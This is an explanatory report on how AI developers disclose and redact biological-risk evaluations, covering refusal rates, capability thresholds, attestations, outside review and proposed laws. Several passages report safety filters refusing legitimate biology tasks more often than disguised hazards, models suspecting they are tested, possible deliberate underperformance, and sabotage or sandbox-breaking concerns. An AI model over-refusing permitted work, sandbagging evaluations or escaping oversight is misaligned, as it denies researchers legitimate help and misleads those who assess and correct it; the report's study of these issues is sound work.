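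A refusal rate in a system card describes the safeguards at the time of testing. An outsider who gets a different figure two months later can't tell from that alone whether the company misreported its result or changed its filters. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and changing a separate filter probably wouldn't count.

BioTIER doesn't measure whether an answer was accurate or would have helped anyone. It also uses only direct questions, with no attempts to trick the model, so a good score doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists tests of such tricks as planned work.

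*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse dangerous requests that look innocent. It included 46 tasks in which the danger was hidden in the attached data, such as a request to produce a protein that turned out to be a toxin. It also included 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research, some of which sounded more alarming than they were. Nearly every combination of model and software tested refused the legitimate tasks more often than the disguised ones.

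The filters seemed to react more to the wording of a request than to the biology. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only another 4%. A company could truthfully report that its safeguards block many biological requests, even if they miss a hazard that a specialist would find by opening the file. But because the filters blocked so many requests, Wintermute and colleagues had only a small sample for judging whether the models themselves could recognise the hidden dangers.

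### What outsiders cannot check without help

Outside researchers can't reproduce a company's score on a private test without the company's help. They can write a similar test, but a different score might only mean that their questions were harder. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that people rarely knew how one company's model performed on another company's tests, except on the published benchmarks where models already scored near the maximum. Independent studies sometimes compared many models, but some didn't name them, so readers couldn't match those results to any company's report.

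SecureBio has since filled part of this gap. Its public dashboard shows results for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings, so readers can compare models without relying on each developer's choice of method. But some of the tests behind the scores are private, as SecureBio's *2025 in Review* acknowledges, so readers have to trust SecureBio instead of the developer. SecureBio has less reason than a developer to make a model look safe, but outsiders still can't check a test for bad questions without seeing it. Wintermute and colleagues likewise published only two of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the rest.

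Claims about elicitation are a partial exception, because outsiders can sometimes prove them wrong. If the yoghurt company says its model can score at most 65% on a published test, and a university group gets 80% from the same model, the company was wrong. If the group gets 60%, the company may be right, or the group may have been less skilled or have run into the safeguards.

Even a report that meets STREAM's standard may rest partly on evidence that readers can't see. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of how to report an overall conclusion well, an imaginary company treats its tests of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence but says it can't describe them in detail. Readers can see how much weight the company gives those tests but can't check whether that weight is justified.

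Outsiders can check far more when a company releases a model's weights, because they can run the model without the company's filters and try to train away its refusals. Malicious users can do the same, and open-weight models also tend to have weaker safeguards. Of the open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts, 47.1%.

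### What a confirmed score says about real danger

Ho and Berg asked whether the tests companies had published by June 2025 could show that AI helps amateurs make biological weapons. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence of this but didn't rule it out, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

An outsider learns more about the danger by confirming a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test than by confirming its WMDP score. The virology test covers practical problems whose solutions experienced researchers often know but seldom write down. WMDP was designed partly to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models. Many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz, and a model could do well on it without being much use in a laboratory.

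Sceptics object that written tests leave out the hardest parts of making a weapon. An amateur would need manual skills learned only through practice, and equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both points seriously but think sceptics may overstate them. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

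SecureBio's results since then have strengthened the evidence on knowledge, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both outscored every expert who took its virology test. They don't address the objection about practical skill. The randomized laboratory trial mentioned earlier tested practical skill more directly and found no significant overall benefit from AI. But Marshall and colleagues note that so many participants didn't complete the whole process, with or without AI, that the trial had limited power to detect a benefit. Participants with AI showed signs of doing better on some individual steps.

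A larger trial could still give misleading results. Ho and Berg warn that researchers may overestimate the danger if they provide a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or underestimate it if they stop after a few weeks when a determined attacker would keep going. To check a company's claim of "no meaningful uplift" in this way, an independent group would need a laboratory, many volunteers and probably several months.

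## Whether developers withhold the same things

Developers publish quite different evidence about biological risk, but readers usually can't tell whether the developers also withhold different things. If a detail appears in one company's report and not in another's, the second company may have judged it too dangerous to publish, run a different test, or never collected it.

The reports also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three new Gemini 4 models that Google released in the same ten days. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October.

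### Similar labels with different meanings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

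Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026), partly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is a sensible way to assess a similar model, but any reason to doubt the judgement about Mythos 5.1 is also a reason to doubt the one about Opus 5.5.

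OpenAI's two capability levels are High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi, who reviews model reports at length, quotes OpenAI's decision that both versions of GPT-6.2 meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

Meta also uses "high", but defines it differently. According to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*, Meta calls a risk high when releasing a model could contribute substantially to a serious threat. Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full would pose a high chemical and biological risk without extra protection. After adding safety training and filters, it rated the risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

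| Company and model | Conclusion on chemical and biological risk | What the conclusion describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | The model's abilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | High | The model's abilities |
| Meta, Muse Wonder Full | High risk not ruled out without extra safeguards; moderate or lower with them | The risk before and after safeguards |

OpenAI's "High" label for GPT-6.2 describes what the model can do, while Meta's "moderate or lower" label for Muse Wonder Full describes the risk that remains once the safeguards are on. The labels therefore don't show that OpenAI released the more dangerous model. Muse Wonder Full might well count as High on OpenAI's scale.

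Google measures its models against what it calls critical capability levels. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google's summary cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. The summary also covers dangers other than biology, so this remark doesn't show whether Argon may have reached a threshold for biological weapons.

### Two ways of testing for help with new biology

Anthropic and OpenAI both test whether their models can help with biology that nobody has done before. This ability matters most for novel weapons, but the two companies measure it so differently that a reader can't compare their results.

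Anthropic tested people working with its model, including in one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the main results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

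The plans were weak. No report so far had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best report overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic also found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work.

A reader can reasonably conclude from this that Mythos 5.2 saves specialists a good deal of time, more than Opus 5.5 did, but has not yet helped them produce a convincing plan. The estimates of time saved deserve some caution because they come from graders' judgements and participants' own opinions, not from a comparison with teams who tried the same task without the model. Participants may misjudge how long they would have taken without it.

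OpenAI's newer tests mostly examine the model on its own. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three that were new to him. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the results are to support the hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and is graded separately on accuracy and novelty. In the third test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow that included modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms and planning how to check its first findings.

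| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People using the model | The model alone |
| Task | Plans for a bacteriophage scenario and a rare-earth scenario | Predicting experimental results, devising computational methods, running a simulated laboratory workflow |
| What the result can show | Whether people turn the model's help into a workable plan | Which research skills the model has |
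| What it leaves open | How well the same people would have done without the model | How much those skills would help a person |

A model that does well on Bio-Probe could help a scientist choose which experiments to run, and it would also save time for a scientist with bad intentions. But the test would not show whether that person could turn a good prediction into a working weapon, which is closer to the question Anthropic asked. A high score on Bio-Probe and a low score in an exercise like Anthropic's would therefore not necessarily conflict.

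It is also hard to tell how much these tests affected OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations used to assess High biological capabilities, those used to assess Critical ones, and "additional informational assessments". These headings help readers see which tests OpenAI relied on for each level. OpenAI describes both Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench as exploratory, which suggests that it does not yet give either much weight.

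### One model with two scores

Two OpenAI products show how much a score can change when the underlying model stays the same. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI did not train it further. The products differ in who may use them and what they refuse to answer.

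OpenAI gave both of them a test of hazardous biological knowledge that it had developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It asked each question 32 times and took the most common answer.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score when refusals don't count as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |

The 15-percentage-point gap between these scores provides almost no information about knowledge, since the weights are identical. If two different companies had published the scores without the refusal rates, a reader would probably have concluded that one had a much more knowledgeable model.

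OpenAI also calculated a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. This raised the result from just below 80%, OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test, to 85.0%. The adjusted score is probably too high, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong, but it is sensible to err in that direction for a safety decision. After the adjustment, the model exceeded the High thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High classification.

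Readers can follow this reasoning because OpenAI published the refusal rate, both scores and the threshold. None of these figures would help an attacker much. A company that published only the 78.3% figure and the 80% threshold would have given readers the wrong impression, even though both numbers are accurate.

Anthropic also offers one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model, Opus 5. A biological evaluation score for Mythos therefore measures abilities that most customers can't easily access,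 while a score for Fable might mainly measure the effect of its filters.

Test settings can also distort a comparison. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a result in the GPT-6 Astra card for a SecureBio test called World Class Bio. The score fell slightly, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but the original figure had stood for eight weeks, and readers could not have spotted the problem without knowing every model's search setting.

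### Missing details that may never have existed

Commentators often complain that they can't interpret the numbers in these reports. Anthropic, for example, reports a feasibility score of no more than 3 out of 10 for Mythos 5.2. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2, but wants to know what higher score would have changed the decision.

Anthropic probably has no numerical cut-off for feasibility. It seems to reach its judgement by weighing many results together, including the kinds of mistake the model makes. thezvi describes this process as a matter of "vibes", though he thinks it usually leads to good decisions. It seems unlikely that Anthropic is withholding a figure for safety, since OpenAI publishes its 80% threshold and a cut-off would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

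A fixed threshold lets outsiders check whether a company followed its own rule, but a model could cross 80% on a knowledge test and still be little help in a laboratory. OpenAI allows for this by calling its threshold indicative. An overall judgement can take such limits into account, but it is harder to check, and a company under commercial pressure could keep finding reasons why its newest model falls short. Anthropic could reduce that worry by describing in advance two or three combinations of results that would count as CB-2. STREAM calls for much the same, but no company had clearly done it in the reports from spring 2025.

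A long report can still leave out what readers need to interpret its results. Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. thezvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating, because it often gave scores and he "had no way to tell what they meant". He also accused Google of comparing Argon with whichever older Gemini model made it look better. His clearest example concerns flattery of users, so it isn't evidence that Google did this in its biology section.

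That section is about ten pages long and also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes threat modelling, assessments against two sets of capability levels, further fixed tests and independent external testing. The section on biological capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card is about sixteen pages long, according to Turner. Page counts are a poor guide to what a reader can conclude, since one added line giving the human experts' score might be more informative than five pages of charts.

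### Whether companies judge the same details dangerous

Some evidence suggests that companies differ in which details they withhold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names eight biological tests in its headings. One is the "Coronavirus-ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen", whose name identifies a family of viruses and the protein on human cells that some of them use to enter. Meta's report on its Code World Model, by contrast, described some private test tasks only as involving harmful biological agents or proxies for them.

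This doesn't show that OpenAI is careless, because the title is unlikely to give an attacker a new idea. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, any interested reader has been able to learn that some coronaviruses enter cells through ACE2. Meta's unnamed agents may be more obscure, in which case naming them would be hazardous. Someone would need to show both companies the same test to find out whether they would treat the same detail differently.

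Another heading in OpenAI's addendum suggests that a company can disclose more over time without creating a hazard. The o3 report used the easier, single-answer format of SecureBio's virology test. The addendum lists "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", which appears to be the harder format that SecureBio recommends. If it is, readers can compare the model's results more directly with those of human experts.

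A developer may also keep a test private for reasons unrelated to weapons. OpenAI has to keep the 21 experimental results in Bio-Probe out of training data, but only until the academics publish their findings. A set of questions about pathogens would stay dangerous much longer. If two companies wrote only that their questions were private, readers could not tell these cases apart.

### Marked redactions

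The most direct way to compare what companies withhold would be to count the marked redactions in their biology sections and sort them by stated reason. The reports' scores and test names can't substitute for that count, so it is still unclear how often companies mark what they remove.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section called "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the redaction practice in its Risk Reports may not apply to its system cards.

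SB 53 lets a company leave material out of its summary without marking the omission. The company with the fewest visible redactions could therefore be the most open of the five or the most secretive.

A high count of marked redactions would also be ambiguous, but less so. If a company marked twenty redactions and explained each one, its readers would know much more about what was missing than if it had marked none, though the company would look more secretive at first glance. Journalists and compilers of safety rankings should not penalise companies for marking redactions, because that would give companies another reason to leave things out silently.

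### Late reports and unclear coverage

Some differences between companies are in timing. When Meta released Muse Wonder, developers could use the model that day, but Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon".

The technical document Meta published at launch, which Clubic describes, includes the conclusion about chemical and biological risk and may have met SB 53's release-day deadline. But people who wanted to examine the additional evaluations had to wait while others were already using the model. They knew to expect more because Meta had promised it. If a company published a short card and promised nothing, readers would have no reason to look again.

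It is hard to tell which Google report covers which model. Google's long safety report concerns Gemini 4 Argon. On 10 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and by 18 November it had also released Hydrogen and Neon. It is unclear whether Google relies on the Argon assessment for the biological risk of the other three.

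That could be reasonable if Argon is the most capable of the four. A company that has shown its strongest model to be safe shouldn't have to repeat every expensive test on a weaker one, and the EU Code of Practice makes a similar allowance. But the company needs to tell readers, if only in a sentence, that it is relying on an earlier report and why that report is good enough. Outsiders also usually don't know how much computing power was used to train each model, so they can't tell whether SB 53 requires a report on it.

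xAI may soon test another part of the rule. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, and that Musk planned a "soft rollout" to some users later that week without setting a date for general release. If Grok 4.8 counts as a new frontier model, its transparency report would probably be due when the first of those users got access. A company that waited until the general release would be late, even if most of the public had not yet noticed the model.

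### The frameworks behind the reports

Each company bases its conclusions on its own framework. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, Google its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The companies' thresholds can differ because SB 53 requires a company to explain how it sets thresholds but doesn't prescribe any.

Anthropic says in its Opus 5.5 card that it tested the model's risks as outlined in its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise about biological testing is easiest to enforce in court if it appears in the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic made the promise only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, it could argue that SB 53 doesn't cover it. The Attorney General might still rely on the ban on misleading statements.

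The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. If an early 2026 model and a late 2026 model both fell short of the threshold, readers can't assume it was the same threshold. The update may be an improvement, and companies ought to revise thresholds as they learn more, but anyone comparing models over a year needs both the old and new wording.

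For the same reason, ranking the companies by their threshold decisions would be a mistake. Suppose one company set its threshold at a model helping a novice with one step of a process, and another set it at a model guiding the novice through the whole process. The first company would declare its threshold crossed much sooner because its rule is stricter, which would make its model look more dangerous even if the two models were equally capable.

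### Which explanations the reports can separate

The reports are good evidence that companies' numbers differ partly because they run different tests. For example, Anthropic asked teams to write plans, and OpenAI asked a model to predict experiments. When a company names its tests and describes their format, readers don't have to guess why its numbers differ from a competitor's.

Differences between the models themselves are much harder to detect. Comparing them requires results from the same test, with the same tools allowed and refusals treated the same way. Refusals alone can account for a difference of 15 percentage points, as OpenAI's two products show. SecureBio's public results come closer to a fair comparison than the companies' own reports usually do.

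Testers also worry that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High biological capability, and raises deliberate underperformance as a possible worry. The lower scores could also have a more mundane cause, such as a change in what the model refuses or ordinary variation between runs. Google addresses the question directly, with a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

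Readers can identify different judgements about hazards only if the companies explain what they withhold. Without an explanation, readers can check whether a competitor has published the same kind of detail. If OpenAI can publish a refusal rate and a threshold for a test of hazardous knowledge, another company would struggle to argue that its own equivalents are too dangerous to publish. This argument is weaker for details tied to a particular model or pathogen, because a list of strong topics may be harmless for one company but reveal a serious weakness for another.

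Lack of effort is the explanation readers suspect first and the hardest one to prove from the reports. A company might publish a report late because it gave safety a low priority, or because its reviewers were being careful about what to release. It might omit a human baseline because nobody bothered, or because recruiting experts would have taken a year. OpenAI's correction to the Astra card shows that even a fairly detailed report can contain an unintended mistake.

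Some omissions suggest a lack of effort more than others. If a detail is harmless, takes only a few words to state and already appears in a competitor's report, neither the danger of publishing it nor the work of providing it explains its absence very well. Examples are the number of questions in a test, the refusal rate and the safeguards in use. Without these details, readers may mistake a model that refuses to answer for one that lacks the knowledge.

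## Ways to verify what has been withheld

Readers can't tell from a report whether a company redacted a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A reviewer who has seen the withheld text could tell them, if competent to judge it and free to speak. Companies, reviewers and legislators have tried or proposed several ways to arrange this, which differ mainly in who picks the reviewer and what the reviewer may publish. A cryptographic commitment only lets an auditor check, years later, that nobody has rewritten the withheld text.

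### Attestation

Under STREAM (McCaslin et al.), a developer loses no credit for withholding a sensitive detail if it says that an independent party received the detail and if that party publishes a relevant statement. STREAM flags the criteria most likely to involve hazardous information. Developers may also use such an attestation for any other detail they reasonably believe would be against the public interest to reveal.

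A statement can be relevant without being much use. Suppose the yoghurt company redacts the search tool and the type of fault, as before, and a university laboratory writes:

> We received the full results of the company's yoghurt evaluation.

Readers now know that someone outside the company has the text, but not whether the laboratory read it or what it thought. A better statement might say:

> On 3 March the company gave us its complete test report, with all 80 questions, the model's answers and a log of every run. We regraded 20 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the company on 19. The public note accurately describes what the two redactions hide. Withholding the search tool was justified, but the company could have described the type of fault in general terms. Neither redaction affects the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. We did not run the model ourselves. The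 company paid us $15,000 and checked this statement for confidential material, but it could not change our findings.

Readers learn from the statement what the laboratory saw, how it used that information, and who paid, without learning anything that would help an attacker. The statement also separates three easily confused judgements: whether the company reported the test accurately, whether it needed to hide the two details, and whether those details change the conclusion.

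METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has published some of the clearest real examples of attestation. They show how attestation can work, but they concern models that might sabotage their developers' work or escape their developers' control, so they don't verify anything about biology.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a "redaction summary statement" at the top. It states that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers most need to know whether the redactions hide anything important, and they can learn that from this statement, but not what kind of material each company withheld or whether METR agreed with the reasons. According to Backlist's *METR's first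 Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep a damaging fact out of the report, but METR could still say that something important was missing.

METR was more specific about what it had redacted from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In an online discussion, Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought this kind of review before publication was reasonable, because METR hadn't intended the document as robust formal oversight.

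Anthropic said that the American and British government institutes would receive a minimally redacted capabilities report for Claude Opus 4. This is not an attestation, because it came from the developer and described what the institutes would receive rather than what they found. An institute would be well placed to provide an attestation, since it can handle classified material and doesn't depend on fees from AI companies. But the companies give it access to their models voluntarily, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

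Independent verifiers are hard to find in biology because so few organisations have the expertise. SecureBio is an obvious candidate, but an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *SecureBio*, lists the organisation as a co-developer of several of the automated tests in that assessment, including long-form virology tasks and a test of evading DNA sellers' screening. SecureBio could fairly confirm that Anthropic had reported the scores correctly, but if it judged the quality of the tests, it would be assessing its own work. Staff from both SecureBio and METR also helped to write STREAM, which creates demand for the kind of statement they are qualified to give. These ties are no reason to distrust either organisation, but an attestation should disclose them.

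Attestations probably fail most often because the developer chooses what the attester sees. The attester could write an honest and detailed statement about a flattering selection of tests. The attester needs the right to ask for more, and it should say whether it got what it asked for.

### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will try to minimise redactions in the public versions of its Risk Reports and will disclose the existence of every redaction. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer leave a redaction undisclosed if the safety concern requires it. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, though it warns that many of these reasons will be "very high-level".

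Outside reviewers get a much fuller text than the public does. Anthropic may redact their copy only to comply with legal prohibitions or to protect its legal rights, not just because material is sensitive. But it may split the report among reviewers by expertise, so a biologist might see only the biology. Anthropic must send reviewers their copy within a week of giving the report to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. It then asks the reviewers for public comments within 30 days.

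Besides assessing the report's evidence and reasoning, the reviewer has to address four points about the redactions, without revealing what they hide:

- their general nature and scope
- whether the reviewer agrees with the publicly stated reasons
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them matters to the reviewer's disagreements with the report

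Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewer's revenue, reputation and success also should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but a group that earns most of its income from AI developers could still meet this condition.

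The policy is much weaker on when a review is required. Anthropic must arrange one only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Because that definition does not include biological capabilities, Anthropic could conclude that a model had crossed both of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, redact the whole biology chapter, and still have no duty to show it to an outsider.

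A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make that judgement. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and any of them could object that the public version hides too much.

In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Trust the power to ask for a review of any Risk Report. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. The article also reports that Anthropic redacted one incident,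 which Claude, the company's own model, judged important and thought Anthropic could publish in some form. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, but an independent one could have determined whether it was right.

Some published reviews assess whether redactions are justified. In October 2025, before the current policy existed, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance.

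A few months later, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on the same four points in Anthropic's policy. The public version had five redacted passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report (METR, 2026). METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on evidence the public couldn't see, which is good practice because it shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

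METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Once METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, it published an updated review and kept the original available, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see the argument that led to the two sides' agreement.

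These reviews have a limited scope. METR describes the work as a critique of the developer's own evidence and arguments, which is different from building an independent case for or against a model's safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, welcomes the transparency that the Risk Reports add but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A reviewer may find a flaw in the company's argument but will have more trouble noticing that the company never ran a particular test.

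Outside review of Anthropic's biological claims is patchier. SecureBio has reported on one of the company's Risk Reports. For Claude Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk before release, although it gave outside parties a near-final version to examine for other risks, such as autonomy. Reviews of Risk Reports can also miss new models, because Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months rather than with each model. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, so even a thorough review of it would not have directly covered Claude Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2, which came out in September and November.

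### Licensed auditors and official standards

An attestation or a voluntary review happens only if the company, or in Anthropic's case its Trust, wants one. A law could make such checks compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, also deal with outside assessors and auditors of AI. An audit requirement helps with redactions only if the auditor can read the unredacted text and someone can act on the findings. Otherwise, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without ever checking what it redacted.

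The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, addresses both points in detail. Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also apply one redaction rule to developers' publications and another to reports by outside assessors.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, developers' publications (section 4(f)) | FRONTIER Act, assessors' reports (section 5(m)) |
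|---|---|---|---|
| How strong the reason must be | "Necessary" for a permitted purpose | Serves a permitted purpose | "Reasonably necessary" for a permitted purpose |
| Must the public version describe and justify each redaction? | As far as the safety concern permits | Yes | Yes, and any omitted annex too |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years, with no stated starting point | At least five years from publication | At least five years from the end of the assessment |
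| Who receives the full text without asking | Nobody | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary |

Unlike SB 53, the rule for developers' own publications doesn't require a redaction to be necessary. It also adds a ground, the protection of "risk-prevention mechanisms", that would fit biology filters better than SB 53's cybersecurity ground does. In return, the developer must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which would be a true confidential annex to a system card that redacts a pathogen.

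The Under Secretary could also issue standards for developers' justifications. These might, for example, rule out "public safety" as too vague by itself, or prohibit developers from redacting the number of questions in a test. The bill permits such standards but doesn't require them.

Two kinds of outside reviewer would see the redacted text. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework, and give that auditor unredacted versions of everything it had published under the act. The developer could require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would judge whether the company's safety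 measures were adequate, as well as whether the company had kept its promises, and would report at least every six months.

The public would get a summary of each report and a redacted copy. An assessor could put hazardous biological information in a confidential annex, but the public version would have to describe and justify what was withheld. The assessor would also have to disclose any material limits on its access and certify that the full report left out nothing material.

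Under the bill, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general who considers a redaction in an assessor's report overbroad can ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days, if necessary by reading the original in private. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees, but a developer that published an improperly redacted report would apparently face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Researchers and journalists couldn't request a review, and the procedure doesn't cover redactions in a developer's own system card, where most of the biology appears.

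The bill would also leave part of the gap between redacting information and omitting it. Developers would have to publish "information relating to" the results of each risk assessment, which the bill later calls "summaries", so anything a company left out of its first draft would never reach the Under Secretary.

The developer would choose and pay its auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. The bill bars developers and compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This immunity removes one reason to assess models carefully, though it may be the only way to persuade anyone to take the job.

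Finding enough qualified people will be difficult too. Singer and colleagues say in their Carnegie study that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Since doing the study, one of them has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic. Because the field is so small, reviewers, regulators and developers will often be former colleagues.

None of this could help readers soon, because large developers would have a year from enactment to arrange their first audit. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the deadline would have been in July 2027.

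### Cryptographic commitments

An auditor who asks for an unredacted report two years after publication has to trust that the company hasn't secretly changed it to look better. A cryptographic commitment lets the auditor check this instead. The illustrative example below again uses the yoghurt company in place of a developer.

The method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

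1. On release day, the company saves its full report, R, and generates a random value, r, that is 256 bits long.
2. It joins the two together and computes c = H(r ‖ R), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". It prints c in the public system card and keeps r and R secret.
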